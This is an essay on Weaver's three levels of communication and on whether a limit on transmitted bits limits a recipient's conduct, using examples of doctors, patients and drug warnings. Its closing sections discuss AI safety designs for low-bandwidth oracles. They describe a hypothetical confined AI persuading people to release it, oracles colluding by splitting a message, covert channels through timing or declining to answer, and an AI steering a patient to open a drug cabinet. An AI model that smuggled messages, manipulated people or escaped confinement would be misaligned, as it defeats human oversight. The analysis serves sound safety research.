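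An overall difference can also hide changes that cancel out. The ten extra patients who stopped might be the only ones the text affected. Or the text might have persuaded 15 patients to stop and annoyed five others into carrying on when they would otherwise have stopped, in which case it influenced 20 people. The clinic's totals would be the same in both cases, and nobody can observe one patient both with and without the text.

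### When the levels give different verdicts

A message can easily succeed at one level and fail at another. Shao and colleagues give two examples involving the technical and semantic levels. In the first, a farmer says "The apple looks good", meaning the fruit, and his grandchild hears every word correctly but thinks he means the phone. In the second, Bob says that Carol does not like carrots, and Ted passes this on to Alice as "Carol dislikes carrots". Alice still gets Bob's meaning, even though the wording has changed.

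A message can likewise succeed at the semantic level but fail at the effectiveness level. The patient with the bad knee understands the doctor's text and takes an ibuprofen tablet anyway. Her text may still have had some influence. He might take one tablet instead of two, or mention the warning to his brother, who is on the same blood thinner and throws away his own ibuprofen.

Now suppose the patient thinks "ibuprofen" is a general word for painkillers. He therefore misunderstands the doctor, who means one specific drug. But ibuprofen is the only painkiller he has, so he still does what she wanted. This time the text fails at the semantic level but succeeds at the effectiveness level.

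That success depends on what happens to be in his cupboard. A month later his daughter offers him paracetamol, which the doctor would have approved, but he refuses it and lies awake with knee pain. He had misunderstood the text from the start, but this didn't affect what he did until his circumstances changed.

A recipient can understand a message without acting as the sender wanted, and can also act that way without understanding it. Level C still depends on the recipient taking some meaning from the message, but that meaning can be wrong, as it was for the patient who gave up all painkillers.

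In a footnote, Weaver repeats a story from the psychologist Karl Lashley in which the recipients of a message may not have understood it at all. According to Lashley, the horses of Elberfeld seemed to have marvellous linguistic and mathematical ability until Pfungst showed that they were only reacting to movements of the trainer's head. Their owner, Krall, responded by asking the horses whether they could see such small movements, and they spelled out an emphatic "No".

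Weaver attached the story to his discussion of Mr X and Mr Y, and the horses' "No" is about as reliable as Mr X's "Certainly, I do". But the story is also a hard case for the effectiveness level. Someone who sets a horse a sum wants the right answer, and he gets it. The horse would not have spelled out that answer if nobody had asked, so the question influenced the horse and produced the desired result. Yet if Pfungst was right, the meaning of the question played no part in the horse's answer. On a strict reading of "received meaning", the question was therefore not effective at all, even though the questioner got the answer he wanted.

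An observer who looked only at the answers would conclude that the horse could do arithmetic. To find out more, he would have to change the situation, for example by putting the trainer behind a screen. If the horse needs to see the trainer's head, it should then give wrong answers. The paracetamol revealed the patient's misunderstanding in much the same way.

A warning can also succeed without influencing the decision it was about. Suppose a patient has already decided to give up ibuprofen because it upsets his stomach. He reads and understands his doctor's text telling him to stop, and he takes no more tablets. The doctor gets the result she wanted, but he would have stopped without the text. To her, he looks the same as a patient who stopped because of it. Her text might still have had a good deal of influence compared with one saying "continue", which could have changed his mind.

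Suppose her text also mentioned the risk of bleeding, which he had not known about. By Carnap and Bar-Hillel's standard, this was new information, even though it did not alter his decision. A year later, his stomach has recovered and his back hurts. His sister offers him ibuprofen, but he remembers the text and says no. The text changed his belief the day he read it but didn't affect his conduct until that belief became relevant, so the doctor would have found no effect on his conduct if she had checked after a week.

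If nobody ever offers the patient ibuprofen again and he never mentions the risk to anyone, the new belief may never affect what he does. By Weaver's account, the warning would then have had no discernible effect. That seems right about the evidence, but the patient would still have been better prepared than before.

### Whether to keep the levels apart

Weaver was being hopeful when he wrote that separating the levels might prove "artificial and undesirable". He believed Shannon's theory partly covered meaning and conduct as well, and a single theory of all three levels would give less reason to separate them.

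The examples of the patients and the horses suggest that the separation between the semantic and effectiveness levels is real. The same text can succeed at one and fail at the other, depending on who reads it, so a single verdict on whether the text "worked" would hide that difference.

Weaver was right, though, that the semantic and effectiveness levels overlap "in a rather vague way". At the semantic level, the received meaning only has to be "satisfactorily close" to the intended one, and how close is satisfactory depends on what the recipient needs to do. The patient took his doctor to mean "stop taking painkillers", which was close enough while ibuprofen was the only painkiller in the house, but not once his daughter brought paracetamol. The levels also overlap because conduct is evidence of understanding. The doctor learns what her patient took her to mean from what he does, whether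 that is putting packets away or answering her questions.

The levels are therefore more useful as separate questions about the same message. They are hard to treat as successive stages, with understanding complete before action begins. The patient may still be taking ibuprofen because he doesn't know what is in his tablets, or he may know and keep taking them because his knee hurts. The doctor can't tell which by counting the tablets he has left. If he doesn't know, she should text him the brand name. That won't help if he is taking them for his knee, and she should offer him something else for the pain.

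## Who worked on the effectiveness level after 1949

Social scientists were already studying the effects of messages when Weaver wrote his essay, some of them with money from the foundation where he worked. The cryptographer Tatsuaki Okamoto nevertheless wrote in *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2019) that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had seriously studied the effectiveness level. His claim is nearly true of mathematicians and engineers.

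### Lasswell's question and Hovland's experiments

In 1948, the year of Shannon's paper, the American political scientist Harold Lasswell proposed that anyone describing an act of communication should ask who says what, in which channel, to whom, with what effect. He assigned each question to a branch of research, the last to effect analysis. For a newspaper headline, the effect is how the reader responds.

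Lasswell's last question is broader than Weaver's because it also covers effects nobody wanted, while Weaver asked only about changes in the desired direction. If a warning about ibuprofen frightened a patient into giving up his blood thinner as well, that would count as an effect in Lasswell's sense. In 1958 Richard Braddock added "Under what circumstances?" and "For what purpose?" to the list, the second because a sender's intention can differ from the actual effect. Critics have complained that Lasswell's questions mark out areas of study without connecting them. The questions also include no method for measuring an effect.

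The Rockefeller Foundation supported this research. Its humanities staff organized a seminar on communication in 1939, which Lasswell and the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld attended, and an early version of the formula circulated there. The foundation also paid for Lazarsfeld's studies of radio audiences and, after the war, for the psychologist Carl Hovland's research on persuasion at Yale. Weaver's own programme at the foundation was in the natural sciences, and he saw Shannon's theory as growing out of physics. In the note that opens his essay, he traces the theory to an observation about entropy that Ludwig Boltzmann made in 1894.

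During the war, Hovland measured the effects of films that the US Army showed its recruits to explain why they were fighting. He published the results with Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield in 1949, the year of Weaver's essay. In one experiment, some units saw *The Battle of Britain* and similar units did not, and both then filled in the same questionnaire. The soldiers who had seen the film knew much more about the air war. The film had less effect on their opinions, and little or none on their willingness to fight, which the army had hoped to raise.

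In Weaver's terms, the film did well at the semantic level and badly at the effectiveness level. Hovland's team compared soldiers who saw it with units that didn't, which gave them the baseline that Weaver left out. They also tested some soldiers nine weeks after the film. These soldiers had forgotten many of the facts, but a few of their opinions had moved further towards the film's point of view, a change that an early test alone would have missed.

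In 1951 Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles but varied the named source. For example, they attributed an article about atomic submarines to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer for some students and to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* for others. The students learned the facts equally well, but more of them changed their opinions when the source seemed trustworthy. Four weeks later, most of that difference had disappeared. So the source of a message can change its influence, at least for a while, even when the words and the facts learned are the same.

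### What people pass on

Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld studied what happens after a message reaches its first recipient. Their book *Personal Influence* (1955) draws on 1945 interviews with about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, on groceries, fashion, films and public affairs. Women who had switched to a new brand, for example, often said that a conversation had influenced them more than an advertisement. Lazarsfeld had already suggested, after studying an election, that ideas flow in two steps, from the media to attentive people and from them to their friends.

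A patient telling his brother that ibuprofen can cause bleeding is the second step in such a flow. Shannon's diagram ends at the patient, so a researcher who stopped there would not learn that the brother had thrown away his tablets.

The Decatur interviews depended on memory and had no control group. A woman who said her neighbour had talked her into a new brand of coffee might have bought it anyway. Hovland's experiments avoided this problem, but the recruits in them were ordered to watch the films and couldn't switch them off. In 1959 Hovland gave this as one reason experiments tend to find larger effects than surveys.

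Both methods also relied mostly on what people said, and a soldier's answer about his willingness to fight is only indirect evidence of how he will behave in battle. But the researchers were clearly asking Weaver's third question, and they answered it by counting the people whose answers changed. They didn't need Shannon's mathematics, because knowing the number of bits in *The Battle of Britain* would not have helped the army judge whether the film worked.

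### Communication researchers who borrowed from Shannon

A few social scientists used information theory, mostly to study understanding. Wilbur Schramm, who had helped publish Weaver's essay as a book, recommended the theory to journalism researchers in a 1955 article. Wilson Taylor, also at the University of Illinois, had already used the idea of redundancy to develop a readability test, which he named the cloze procedure. He deleted words from a passage at regular intervals, asked readers to fill the gaps and counted how many they got right. A clinic could use the test to find out whether patients understand its leaflet on blood thinners, but not whether they will follow the instructions.

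In *Information as a Construct in Human Communication Systems*, Clyde Morris (1968) reviewed how communication researchers had used the word "information" over the previous twenty years and found that they sometimes used it as loosely as everyone else. He distinguished Shannon's sense from three others. The one closest to the effectiveness level concerned the state of a communication system, including how its actions relate to its goals.

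Morris gave the example of a butler, Harry, who opens the door if a visitor rings or knocks. On Harry's days off, his brother Alfred stands in and opens the door only if the visitor does both. A visitor who just rings will get in on most days, but not on Alfred's. An engineer who studied only the bell could not predict this difference, because the bell is the same on both days.

### Wiener's test

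Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), came close to the effectiveness level in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He counted information as semantically significant if it reaches a mechanism in the receiver that can act on it. By this test, a temperature reading is significant if it reaches the switch that turns on the boiler. A doctor's text that ends up in the patient's junk folder is not significant, although it has reached his phone.

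Wiener called this semantics, but his test concerns action more than whether two people agree on a meaning. It is still less demanding than Weaver's third question. If a patient reads the warning, understands it and takes his ibuprofen anyway, the warning passes Wiener's test, because the patient's brain could have acted on it. Wiener had worked on anti-aircraft guns during the war. In such machines there is hardly any gap between being able to act on a signal and acting on it, because the gun turns when the signal reaches the motor.

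His test also gives only a yes or a no, so it can't show which of two significant messages had more effect. *Control Information Theory* (2007), an article in a systems science journal, makes the related criticism that Wiener's framework lacked a definition of information based on its function, and argues that this is one reason social scientists have made little use of cybernetics.

### Ackoff's three effects

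Russell Ackoff directed an operations research group at the Case Institute of Technology in Cleveland. Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions, such as how much stock a factory should keep. Ackoff's *Towards a Behavioral Theory of Communication* (1958) starts from the recipient's decision, whereas Shannon had started from the sender's choice of message. A 1957 memorandum in Case's *Research Reports from the Department of Operations* had outlined the same scheme.

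Ackoff's recipient is in a "purposeful state", which means that he wants something and has at least two ways of pursuing it, one of which works better than the other. Ackoff (1962), in *A definitial note on cooperation, conflict, and competition*, describes such a state with three kinds of number:

- P, the probability that the recipient will choose a particular action.
- E, the efficiency of an action, meaning the probability that a particular outcome will follow if he chooses it.
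- V, the relative value to him of each outcome.

The expected value of the state is the sum of P × E × V over every pairing of an action with an outcome. A message informs the recipient if it changes P, instructs him if it changes E and motivates him if it changes V. Ackoff measured each effect by comparing the state before and after the message.

Ackoff (1971), in *Towards a System of Systems Concepts*, explained how one might observe the relative value of an outcome. It is the probability that a person would bring about that outcome if they were certain to get whichever of the possible outcomes they chose.

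Suppose the patient with the bad knee has given up ibuprofen and chooses each night between paracetamol and a stronger tablet from his doctor. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that he either sleeps well and misses his early walk with a friend, or sleeps badly and is up in time for it. If he could pick either outcome for certain, he would choose the good sleep six times in ten, so its relative value is 0.6 and that of the walk is 0.4.

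The stronger tablet gives him a good sleep with probability 0.7, and paracetamol with probability 0.3. The stronger tablet is therefore worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, and paracetamol 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46. At first he is equally likely to take either, so the expected value of his state is 0.50.

The doctor could now send him any of three texts. "The stronger tablet is safe with your blood thinner" might raise the probability that he takes the tablet to 0.9. "Take it an hour before bed" might raise the probability that it works to 0.9. "Sleep will help your knee recover" might raise the relative value of a good sleep to 0.8.

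| The text | P (stronger tablet) | E (good sleep, stronger tablet) | V (good sleep) | Probability of a good sleep | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| Informs | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.532 |
| Instructs | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.520 |
| Motivates | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| Does all three | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.704 |

Of the three, informing in Ackoff's sense is the closest to Weaver's third question, because P describes what the patient does. But this is an odd use of "informing". If the doctor had just written "Take the stronger tablet" and he had obeyed, she would have informed him without telling him any facts. And a fact that doesn't affect tonight's choice carries no information in this sense, even if it stops him from accepting his sister's ibuprofen a year later.

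The instructing text improves his nights without changing how often he takes the stronger tablet. The motivating text changes what he wants, but not his choices or his nights. In practice, it would probably also lead him to take the stronger tablet more often, but Ackoff defines a change in wanting separately from a change in choosing.

The last row of the table shows a problem with the total. When one text does all three things, the probability of a good sleep rises from 0.50 to 0.84. That improvement is worth 0.068 by the patient's old values but 0.204 by the new ones the text gave him. A sender could therefore get a better score by persuading people to want what they were going to get anyway. For example, if the patient were already taking the stronger tablet nine nights in ten, the motivating text alone would raise his expected value from 0.532 to 0.596 without changing his nights.

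Defining value by choice also causes trouble when some outcomes are much worse than others. If the patient could have a good sleep, a bad sleep or a serious bleed, he would choose the good sleep every time, so the bad sleep and the bleed would both have a relative value of zero, even though he would prefer the bad sleep to the bleed.

Ackoff did address whose desires count, a question Weaver left open. In the 1958 paper he allowed for calculating the value of the recipient's state to somebody else. The friend who waits for the patient every morning might give a weight of 0.2 to the good sleep and 0.8 to the walk. For her, the text that does all three things would lower the value of his state from 0.50 to about 0.30.

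In 1962 Ackoff defined one party's degree of cooperation with another as how much its presence, compared with its absence, changes the expected value of the other's state. This is a measure of influence, and if the change is negative, the two are in conflict. A fraudster who persuades a pensioner to hand over her savings gains from her presence, while she loses from his. Ackoff supposed that this kind of relationship "might be called normal exploitation".

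### Later attempts at a measure

Several information scientists kept Ackoff's comparison of before and after but measured only the total change. In *A generalized conceptual development for the analysis and flow of information*, Whittemore and Yovits (1973) defined the amount of information in a message as the change it makes to the value of the decision-maker's state. This is close to what economists call the value of information, the gain in expected payoff from being able to act on a signal. Yovits, Foulk and Rose (1981), at Ohio State University, reported preliminary experiments for a general theory that treats information as data of value in decision-making.

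In *Towards a Theory of Pragmatic Information, with Applications*, Weinberger (2024) measures how far a message shifts the probabilities that inform a decision, using a standard formula for the distance between two sets of probabilities. He deliberately leaves value out of the measure. Suppose a patient thinks ibuprofen is equally likely to be safe or unsafe for him, and a text makes him 90 per cent sure that it is unsafe. In the usual form of the formula, the text contains 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits, of pragmatic information.

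A text that made him 90 per cent sure that ibuprofen was safe would also contain 0.53 bits, so Weinberger's measure, like entropy, can stay the same when messages are swapped. It improves on entropy in one respect, because a text that doesn't change the patient's beliefs scores zero however surprising its wording. But it measures only the change in his beliefs, and he may still take the tablet after reading that it is unsafe.

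Okamoto took a different approach, based on complexity. He compared 1,000 characters typed at random by a chimpanzee with 1,000 characters of Shakespeare. The chimpanzee's text has the higher entropy, but Okamoto wanted a measure that rates Shakespeare higher. He used the size of the smallest circuit, of a type he specifies, that can simulate the source of the text. A small circuit can produce random typing, but simulating the way Shakespeare chose his words would take a much larger one.

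Okamoto bases a theory of meaning on this measure, and then a theory of effectiveness that includes an "effectiveness coding theorem". He claims that it is the first theory of Level C. Ackoff has a good claim to have produced one sixty years earlier, although he offered definitions rather than theorems. Complexity also seems unlikely to show whether a message worked. A patient who takes ibuprofen every night and one who never takes it both behave very simply, so the complexity of their behavior would hardly help to tell them apart.

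### The return of Weaver's levels in wireless engineering

Engineers returned to Weaver's levels around 2019, when fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks were arriving. In *Semantic-Effectiveness Filtering and Control for Post-5G Wireless Connectivity*, Popovski, Simeone and colleagues (2019) argue that engineers who work only on the technical problem may get stuck in "Shannon's trap". They write that moving bits has become a commodity, and that the money and political power have gone to companies such as Google and Amazon, which deal with what the bits are for. They also note that communications engineers have been leaving for jobs in machine learning.

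They propose letting applications filter and control traffic at every layer of a wireless network. In an ordinary network, the lower layers carry packets without regard to their use, in keeping with Shannon's argument. Popovski and colleagues want the network to drop packets that are irrelevant, which they class as a semantic problem, or not useful, which they class as an effectiveness problem. A network collecting data to train a machine learning model, for example, would drop data from an untrustworthy source as irrelevant, and sound data that would barely change the model as not useful.

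Popovski and colleagues suggest that a sensor should transmit a reading only when the device that uses it has mispredicted the value by enough to matter. Suppose a sensor in a hospital pharmacy reports the temperature of a drug fridge to a controller that runs the cooling, and the controller can predict the temperature fairly well from past readings. If it predicts 4.0 degrees and the sensor measures 4.1, sending the reading would be accurate but useless, because the cooling would carry on as before. Popovski and colleagues would judge the system by whether the drugs stay cold, rather than by how many readings arrive correctly, as a conventional engineer would.

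They also report a test with a measurable result. Several devices, each holding its own images of handwritten digits, jointly trained a small neural network to recognise the digits. At each step, a central receiver needed the average of the devices' proposed changes to the network. In the standard method, each device sends its changes separately and the receiver calculates the average. In the alternative, all the devices transmit at once, their radio waves add up in the air, and the receiver estimates the average from the combined signal.

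The trained network recognised digits significantly more accurately with the second method, and that method's advantage grew with the number of devices. With the standard method, accuracy fell as more devices shared the same radio spectrum. Popovski and colleagues class computing an average as a semantic task, but they judge the result by performance, which is also how they interpret Level C. The saving comes from giving up the generality Shannon wanted. The receiver gets the average it needs but can't recover what each device proposed.

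In their version, Level C concerns whether the "conduct or action of the system" accomplishes a desired task, whereas Weaver asked about the conduct of the recipient. This change makes effectiveness much easier to measure, because the engineer decides what the task is before building anything. For example, a pharmacy needs its fridge to keep drugs between two and eight degrees, and only the pharmacy's goal matters because the fridge has none.

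In his 1971 paper, Ackoff called this the difference between a reaction and a response. A change in a system is a reaction if another event is sufficient to cause it, as when a light comes on because somebody turned the switch. It is a response if the other event is necessary but not sufficient, as when a person turns on the light because it is getting dark. By these definitions, the cooling reacts to a reading, while the patient responds to a text and is partly responsible for what happens next. Ackoff also noted that a computer that plays both draughts and noughts and crosses does not choose which game to play. People can change their goals even when their circumstances stay the same.

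Popovski and colleagues' other example is online shopping, where they relate effectiveness to sales figures and the success of targeted advertising. The receiver is again a person, but the shop still sets the task, so a sale counts as a success even if the customer later regrets it.

### Why the two literatures seldom met

The neglect shows in surveys of what information is. In *What is Information such that there can be Information Systems?*, Mingers and Standing (2014) sort the best-known theories by level in a table. The row for the intention and effects of information contains only Mingers's own theory, while the row for meaning contains four. Ackoff and Yovits would both belong in the intention and effects row, but the table omits them. Mingers and Standing didn't try to cover every theory, but the omission suggests that these two had received little attention.

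Mingers and Standing also cite a survey of 60 research papers on information systems, 80 per cent of which implicitly treated information as processed data. On that view, information is the same for everyone who receives it, so there is little reason to ask what different recipients do with it.

A table of persuasion research would look very different, because Hovland's successors have continued to compare people who received a message with people who didn't, and experimenters now use the same design to test how persuasive AI systems are. Okamoto's remark is fair if it refers to information theorists, who did not work on the effectiveness level, although Ackoff was an exception.

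Persuasion researchers varied the source of a message, its arguments and its audience, but they had little reason to ask how many different messages the sender could have chosen from. The army, for example, could show its recruits a film of any length. Studying a limit on an adviser's answers requires both the engineers' methods for counting possible messages and Hovland's methods for measuring how a message affects people.

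## Whether a limit on bits is a limit on conduct

Weaver thought that any limit on the symbols people can transmit also limits what those symbols can mean and what they can make anyone do. If he was right, an engineer could restrain an AI adviser by limiting the number of different answers it can give, without studying the people who read them.

### Weaver's argument, step by step

Weaver made the argument in two sentences. The semantic and effectiveness levels can use only the signal accuracies that are possible at the technical level, so any limitations found there "necessarily apply to levels B and C". In the case of a doctor texting a patient, the argument needs three premises:

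1. What the doctor has in mind can affect the patient's understanding and conduct only through the signal that reaches him.
2. The channel limits how much that signal can depend on what she sent.
3. Nothing the patient does with the signal can recover what the channel lost.

Weaver states something close to the second premise and takes the other two for granted. A patient who reads "ibuprofin" and corrects the spelling is not a counterexample to the third, because he relies on the letters that arrived to identify the word. If the whole word were missing, he could only guess.

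The "limitations" in the conclusion that carry over to the higher levels are limits on how many different messages the recipient can tell apart. They can't be individual errors, because an error at the technical level doesn't always cause one at the semantic level. In the example from Shao and colleagues, Ted changes Bob's wording and Alice still understands what Bob meant. *Beyond Transmitting Bits* (2022) remarks that Weaver excluded semantics from Shannon's theory and still claimed that the theory had implications for the two higher levels. These positions are consistent, because a theory that ignores meaning can still limit how many different meanings get through.

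### The data-processing inequality

The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, makes this argument rigorous. Let W be whatever an AI adviser knows or wants, M the answer it gives, and A what the patient then does. Suppose W affects A only through M, so that once you know the answer, learning W doesn't help you predict what the patient will do. This is a Markov chain, written W → M → A. The theorem implies that the patient's conduct can't contain more information about W than the answer does.

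Tulsiani (2025), in the university lecture notes *Information and Coding Theory*, gives a short proof that the conduct can't provide more information about W than the answer does. The information that the answer and the conduct together provide about W equals the information from the answer plus whatever the conduct adds for someone who already knows the answer. By the definition of a Markov chain, the conduct adds nothing for that person, so the two together provide exactly as much as the answer alone. The conduct by itself can't provide more than the two together. Xie, in another set of lecture notes, puts the result in words: "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference."

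The information in the answer has a ceiling of its own. It can't exceed the answer's entropy, which is greatest when all the permitted answers are equally likely, as Shannon noted. With N permitted answers, therefore,

I(W; A) ≤ I(W; M) ≤ log₂ N

where I stands for mutual information.

Suppose an AI system correctly tells each patient whether to continue or stop taking tablets that may be unsafe with their blood thinner. The tablets are safe for half the patients, so each answer carries one bit. If patients follow the answer four times in five and otherwise do the opposite, each patient's choice carries only 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits about whether the tablets are safe. If patients always did the opposite, each choice would carry a full bit again, even though every patient would be choosing wrongly.

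### Whether meaning can exceed the capacity

The same theorem covers the semantic level, because one can add the patient's understanding to the chain between the answer and his conduct. *Semantic Channel Theory* (Xu, 2026) uses the theorem to prove that a semantic channel's capacity can't exceed that of the underlying physical channel, and *Semantic Rate-Distortion Theory* (2026) contains the same proof. *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a fixed physical channel, using a different measure of meaning.

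The semantic limit can also be the tighter of the two. Xu shows that if the sender and receiver have different vocabularies, some loss of meaning is unavoidable even when every symbol arrives intact. For example, a patient who has never heard the word "ibuprofen" will miss some of the meaning of a message that uses it, even over a perfect phone line.

Niu and Zhang (2024), in *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication*, claim the opposite, that semantic capacity is at least as large as ordinary capacity and can be larger. Their theory starts from synonyms. Describing a woman as "happy and content" or as "joyful and content" makes little difference to the meaning, so a system that conveys either phrase succeeds.

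Synonyms can save bits. If a clinic has four equally likely texts, two meaning "stop" and two meaning "continue", choosing the wording takes two bits but choosing the meaning takes only one. But Niu and Zhang also change the formula for mutual information. The usual formula adds the entropies of the input and output, then subtracts the entropy of the pair. Theirs subtracts the entropy of the pair's meanings, which is smaller, so the result is larger.

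Suppose a sender can say only "happy" or "joyful", which mean the same thing, and she chooses each half the time and sends it over an error-free line. The new formula gives 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 bits, although the recipient learns nothing about her meaning, because it was never in doubt. The formula therefore doesn't measure how many meanings a recipient can tell apart, and its result can exceed the ordinary capacity without contradicting the data-processing inequality.

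### What the adviser can choose

For a given patient and question, each permitted answer leads to one pattern of conduct, so an adviser with N answers can select among at most N patterns. If the patient's response also depends on chance, such as whether his knee hurts that evening, he might do many different things, but the adviser can still select among at most N sets of odds for what he does.

A pattern of conduct may include everything the patient does for the next ten years and everything he tells his brother. In Xu's theory, a receiver who can draw logical conclusions needs to receive only a core of facts and can work out the rest. Likewise, a patient who learns that his tablets are ibuprofen can work out that he should put three packets away and cancel an order. None of this increases the number of patterns the adviser can choose between. Even if a million people read one answer, their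 combined conduct can still follow only N patterns.

The bound limits how precisely an AI system can direct a person's actions. Suppose the system wants a patient to open a hospital drug cabinet. The cabinet has a four-digit code that the system knows and he doesn't, and he can try only once. If the system can only answer yes or no, its answer can lead him to at most two of the 10,000 possible codes, so the plan will work at most twice in 10,000 times, however clever the system is. Plans that depend on longer exact instructions, such as a long computer program that somebody has to type in, are even less likely to work.

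Counting gives a stronger result here than mutual information does. Tulsiani also proves Fano's inequality, which converts leftover uncertainty into a minimum error rate. For the cabinet, the inequality implies that the patient will fail at least 89 per cent of the time, whereas counting the codes gives 99.98 per cent.

The theorem limits how finely conduct can depend on what the adviser knows or wants, but an answer can still change conduct greatly compared with a baseline such as no answer. Suppose a system replies "stop" to everybody who asks about any drug. Its answers have zero entropy, so they carry no information about anything it knows, yet a patient who would otherwise have kept taking the drug may stop.

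### Counting every output

The figure log₂ N is correct only if N counts every output the recipient could distinguish. A system that can say "yes", say "no" or decline to answer has three outputs, or 1.58 bits rather than one. Delays also count. If the system can say "yes" or "no" after any whole number of seconds from 1 to 60, and the recipient can see a clock, it has 120 outputs, or 6.9 bits. An engineer can remove the information carried by timing by releasing every answer after exactly one minute.

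The chain W → M → A also fails if what the adviser knows can reach the patient by another route, such as a second system that passes on the adviser's views or an employee who reads its working notes and mentions them to him. It fails too if the patient already knows some of the same things. If he tells the adviser that he takes a blood thinner, that fact becomes part of W, and it will affect his conduct whatever the adviser replies. His conduct may then share more than log₂ N bits with W, although the extra bits didn't come from the adviser. Once we hold fixed what he already knew, the inequality is true again for the remaining information, provided the adviser's answer is the only other connection between W and his conduct.

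Information also accumulates over a series of answers. Tulsiani proves the chain rule for mutual information, by which the total is the sum of what each answer adds to those before it. Each answer can add at most log₂ N bits, so k answers can carry up to k × log₂ N. Ten yes-or-no answers allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, or 3¹⁰ = 59,049 if the system can also decline to answer. The maximum is the same even if the patient chooses each question based on earlier answers. Someone who asks 20 yes-or-no questions a day for a year receives up to 7,300 bits, enough for about 900 characters of text in an ordinary computer encoding.

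Examining the answers one at a time can't show how much information they carry together. Suppose two copies of a system both have a record of whether the drug cabinet is unlocked and of the result of the same coin toss. The first copy says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The second gives the same answer as the first if the cabinet is unlocked and the opposite answer if it is locked. Either answer alone is as random as the coin and carries no information about the cabinet, but comparing the two shows whether it is unlocked. Tulsiani's notes include an example with the same structure, in which two variables share no information until a third is known.

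### The capacity of the audience

Weaver held that the limits of Level A also apply to the other two levels, but he considered this less significant than his claim that the theory of Level A is largely a theory of those levels as well.

The data-processing inequality doesn't support this stronger claim. It rules out some relationships between what a sender knows and what a recipient does, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining ones will occur. Knowing that a patient has received one bit doesn't help anyone predict whether he will put his tablets away. Weaver argued mainly from the theory's generality, noting that it covers words, music and pictures and is the basis of cryptography. He conceded that a complete account of translation would have to consider meaning. He also had a "vague feeling", for which he gave no argument, that information and meaning might be like certain pairs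 of quantities in quantum mechanics, where insisting on more of one means sacrificing some of the other.

Weaver's analogy between the capacity of an audience and that of a channel led him to expect that overloading an audience would confuse it generally instead of wasting only the excess. But channels don't have to behave like that. In the proof of his theorem about noisy channels, Shannon points out that a sender whose source exceeds the capacity can transmit as much as the channel will carry and ignore the rest. If the source produces 1,000 bits per second and the line carries 919, for example, the sender can drop 81 bits each second and get the others through almost perfectly. No code can do much better, so overloading causes general confusion only if the sender uses a worse one.

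A patient given a leaflet of 30 instructions might follow the first ten and ignore the rest, or might mix them all up. Only observing patients can show which happens, because the theorem describes what the best possible code would achieve, and nobody designed the patient's memory to match the leaflet. If audiences do have a limited capacity, it would be one more stage that the message passes through, so it could lower the limit on conduct below log₂ N but not raise it.

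### The low-bandwidth oracle

Some AI safety researchers have tried to use the ceiling. They call an AI system that can only answer questions an oracle. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an early paper on the subject, suggests restricting an oracle's output to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", so that it would need much longer to persuade anyone to do anything. It also warns that each further question gives the oracle another chance to pass on part of a secret message, and that longer answers increase the risk too. A probability between 0 and 1, given to three decimal places, has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry nearly ten bits, about as much as ten yes-or-no answers. According to the paper, however, the user may need fewer follow-up questions after such an estimate.

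In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) developed this idea into a design called the low-bandwidth oracle. They assume that the system is arbitrarily intelligent, wants people to release it from confinement, and could say at least one thing that would eventually make them do so. They therefore let it choose only from a list of permitted answers that excludes anything that would lead people to release it. In the most extreme version, people ask it a single question and it can reply only "yes" or "no".

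They also require that the system's reward be limited to one episode, so that it optimizes only for the reward for its next answer and not for the state of the world many questions later. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless one by one but dangerous together. Ten yes-or-no answers still allow 1,024 sequences, but a system that optimizes only for its next answer has no incentive to produce any particular one. An engineer can't check what a system optimizes for simply by counting, as they can with the length of the list.

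Armstrong and O'Rourke also discuss using several oracles. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle would choose from 32 safe messages, but the reader would combine the halves into one of 1,024 messages, most of which nobody has considered. The two oracles could each supply half of a message that persuades the reader to release them.

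Their solution is to check the first half before asking for the second. If people can verify that the first five bits belong to the correct answer, they can reward the first oracle, shut it down and go on to the next. Only 32 complete messages are then possible. If nobody can judge the first half without seeing the second, the method isn't safe. The best questions are therefore ones that people can split into small parts and verify one at a time.

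Ordinary medical advice can go wrong in the same way without any plotting. A patient asks one system whether he may take a certain blood thinner and another whether he may take ibuprofen for his knee. Each system may sensibly say yes to the question it was asked, but if he takes both drugs, he could have a serious bleed.

### Checking what each answer would lead to

This design depends on how people draw up the list. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the people doing so must make sure it contains no answer that might lead to the system's release. For more general answers, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. Message length belongs to the technical level, but to find the shortest dangerous message, somebody has to work out what readers would do on receiving each short one. The result also depends on what sender and reader have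 agreed in advance, because a single digit can stand for the whole Bible, or for many pages of instructions that the reader already has.

If the list of answers is short, a reviewer can consider what would follow from each answer or combination of answers, spending, say, one minute on each.

| Five-bit answers in a row | Possible sequences | Time to review them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 minutes |
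| 2 | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| 3 | 32,768 | 23 days |
| 4 | 1,048,576 | 2 years |

One minute is optimistic, given that the conduct to consider includes later choices and what people tell each other.

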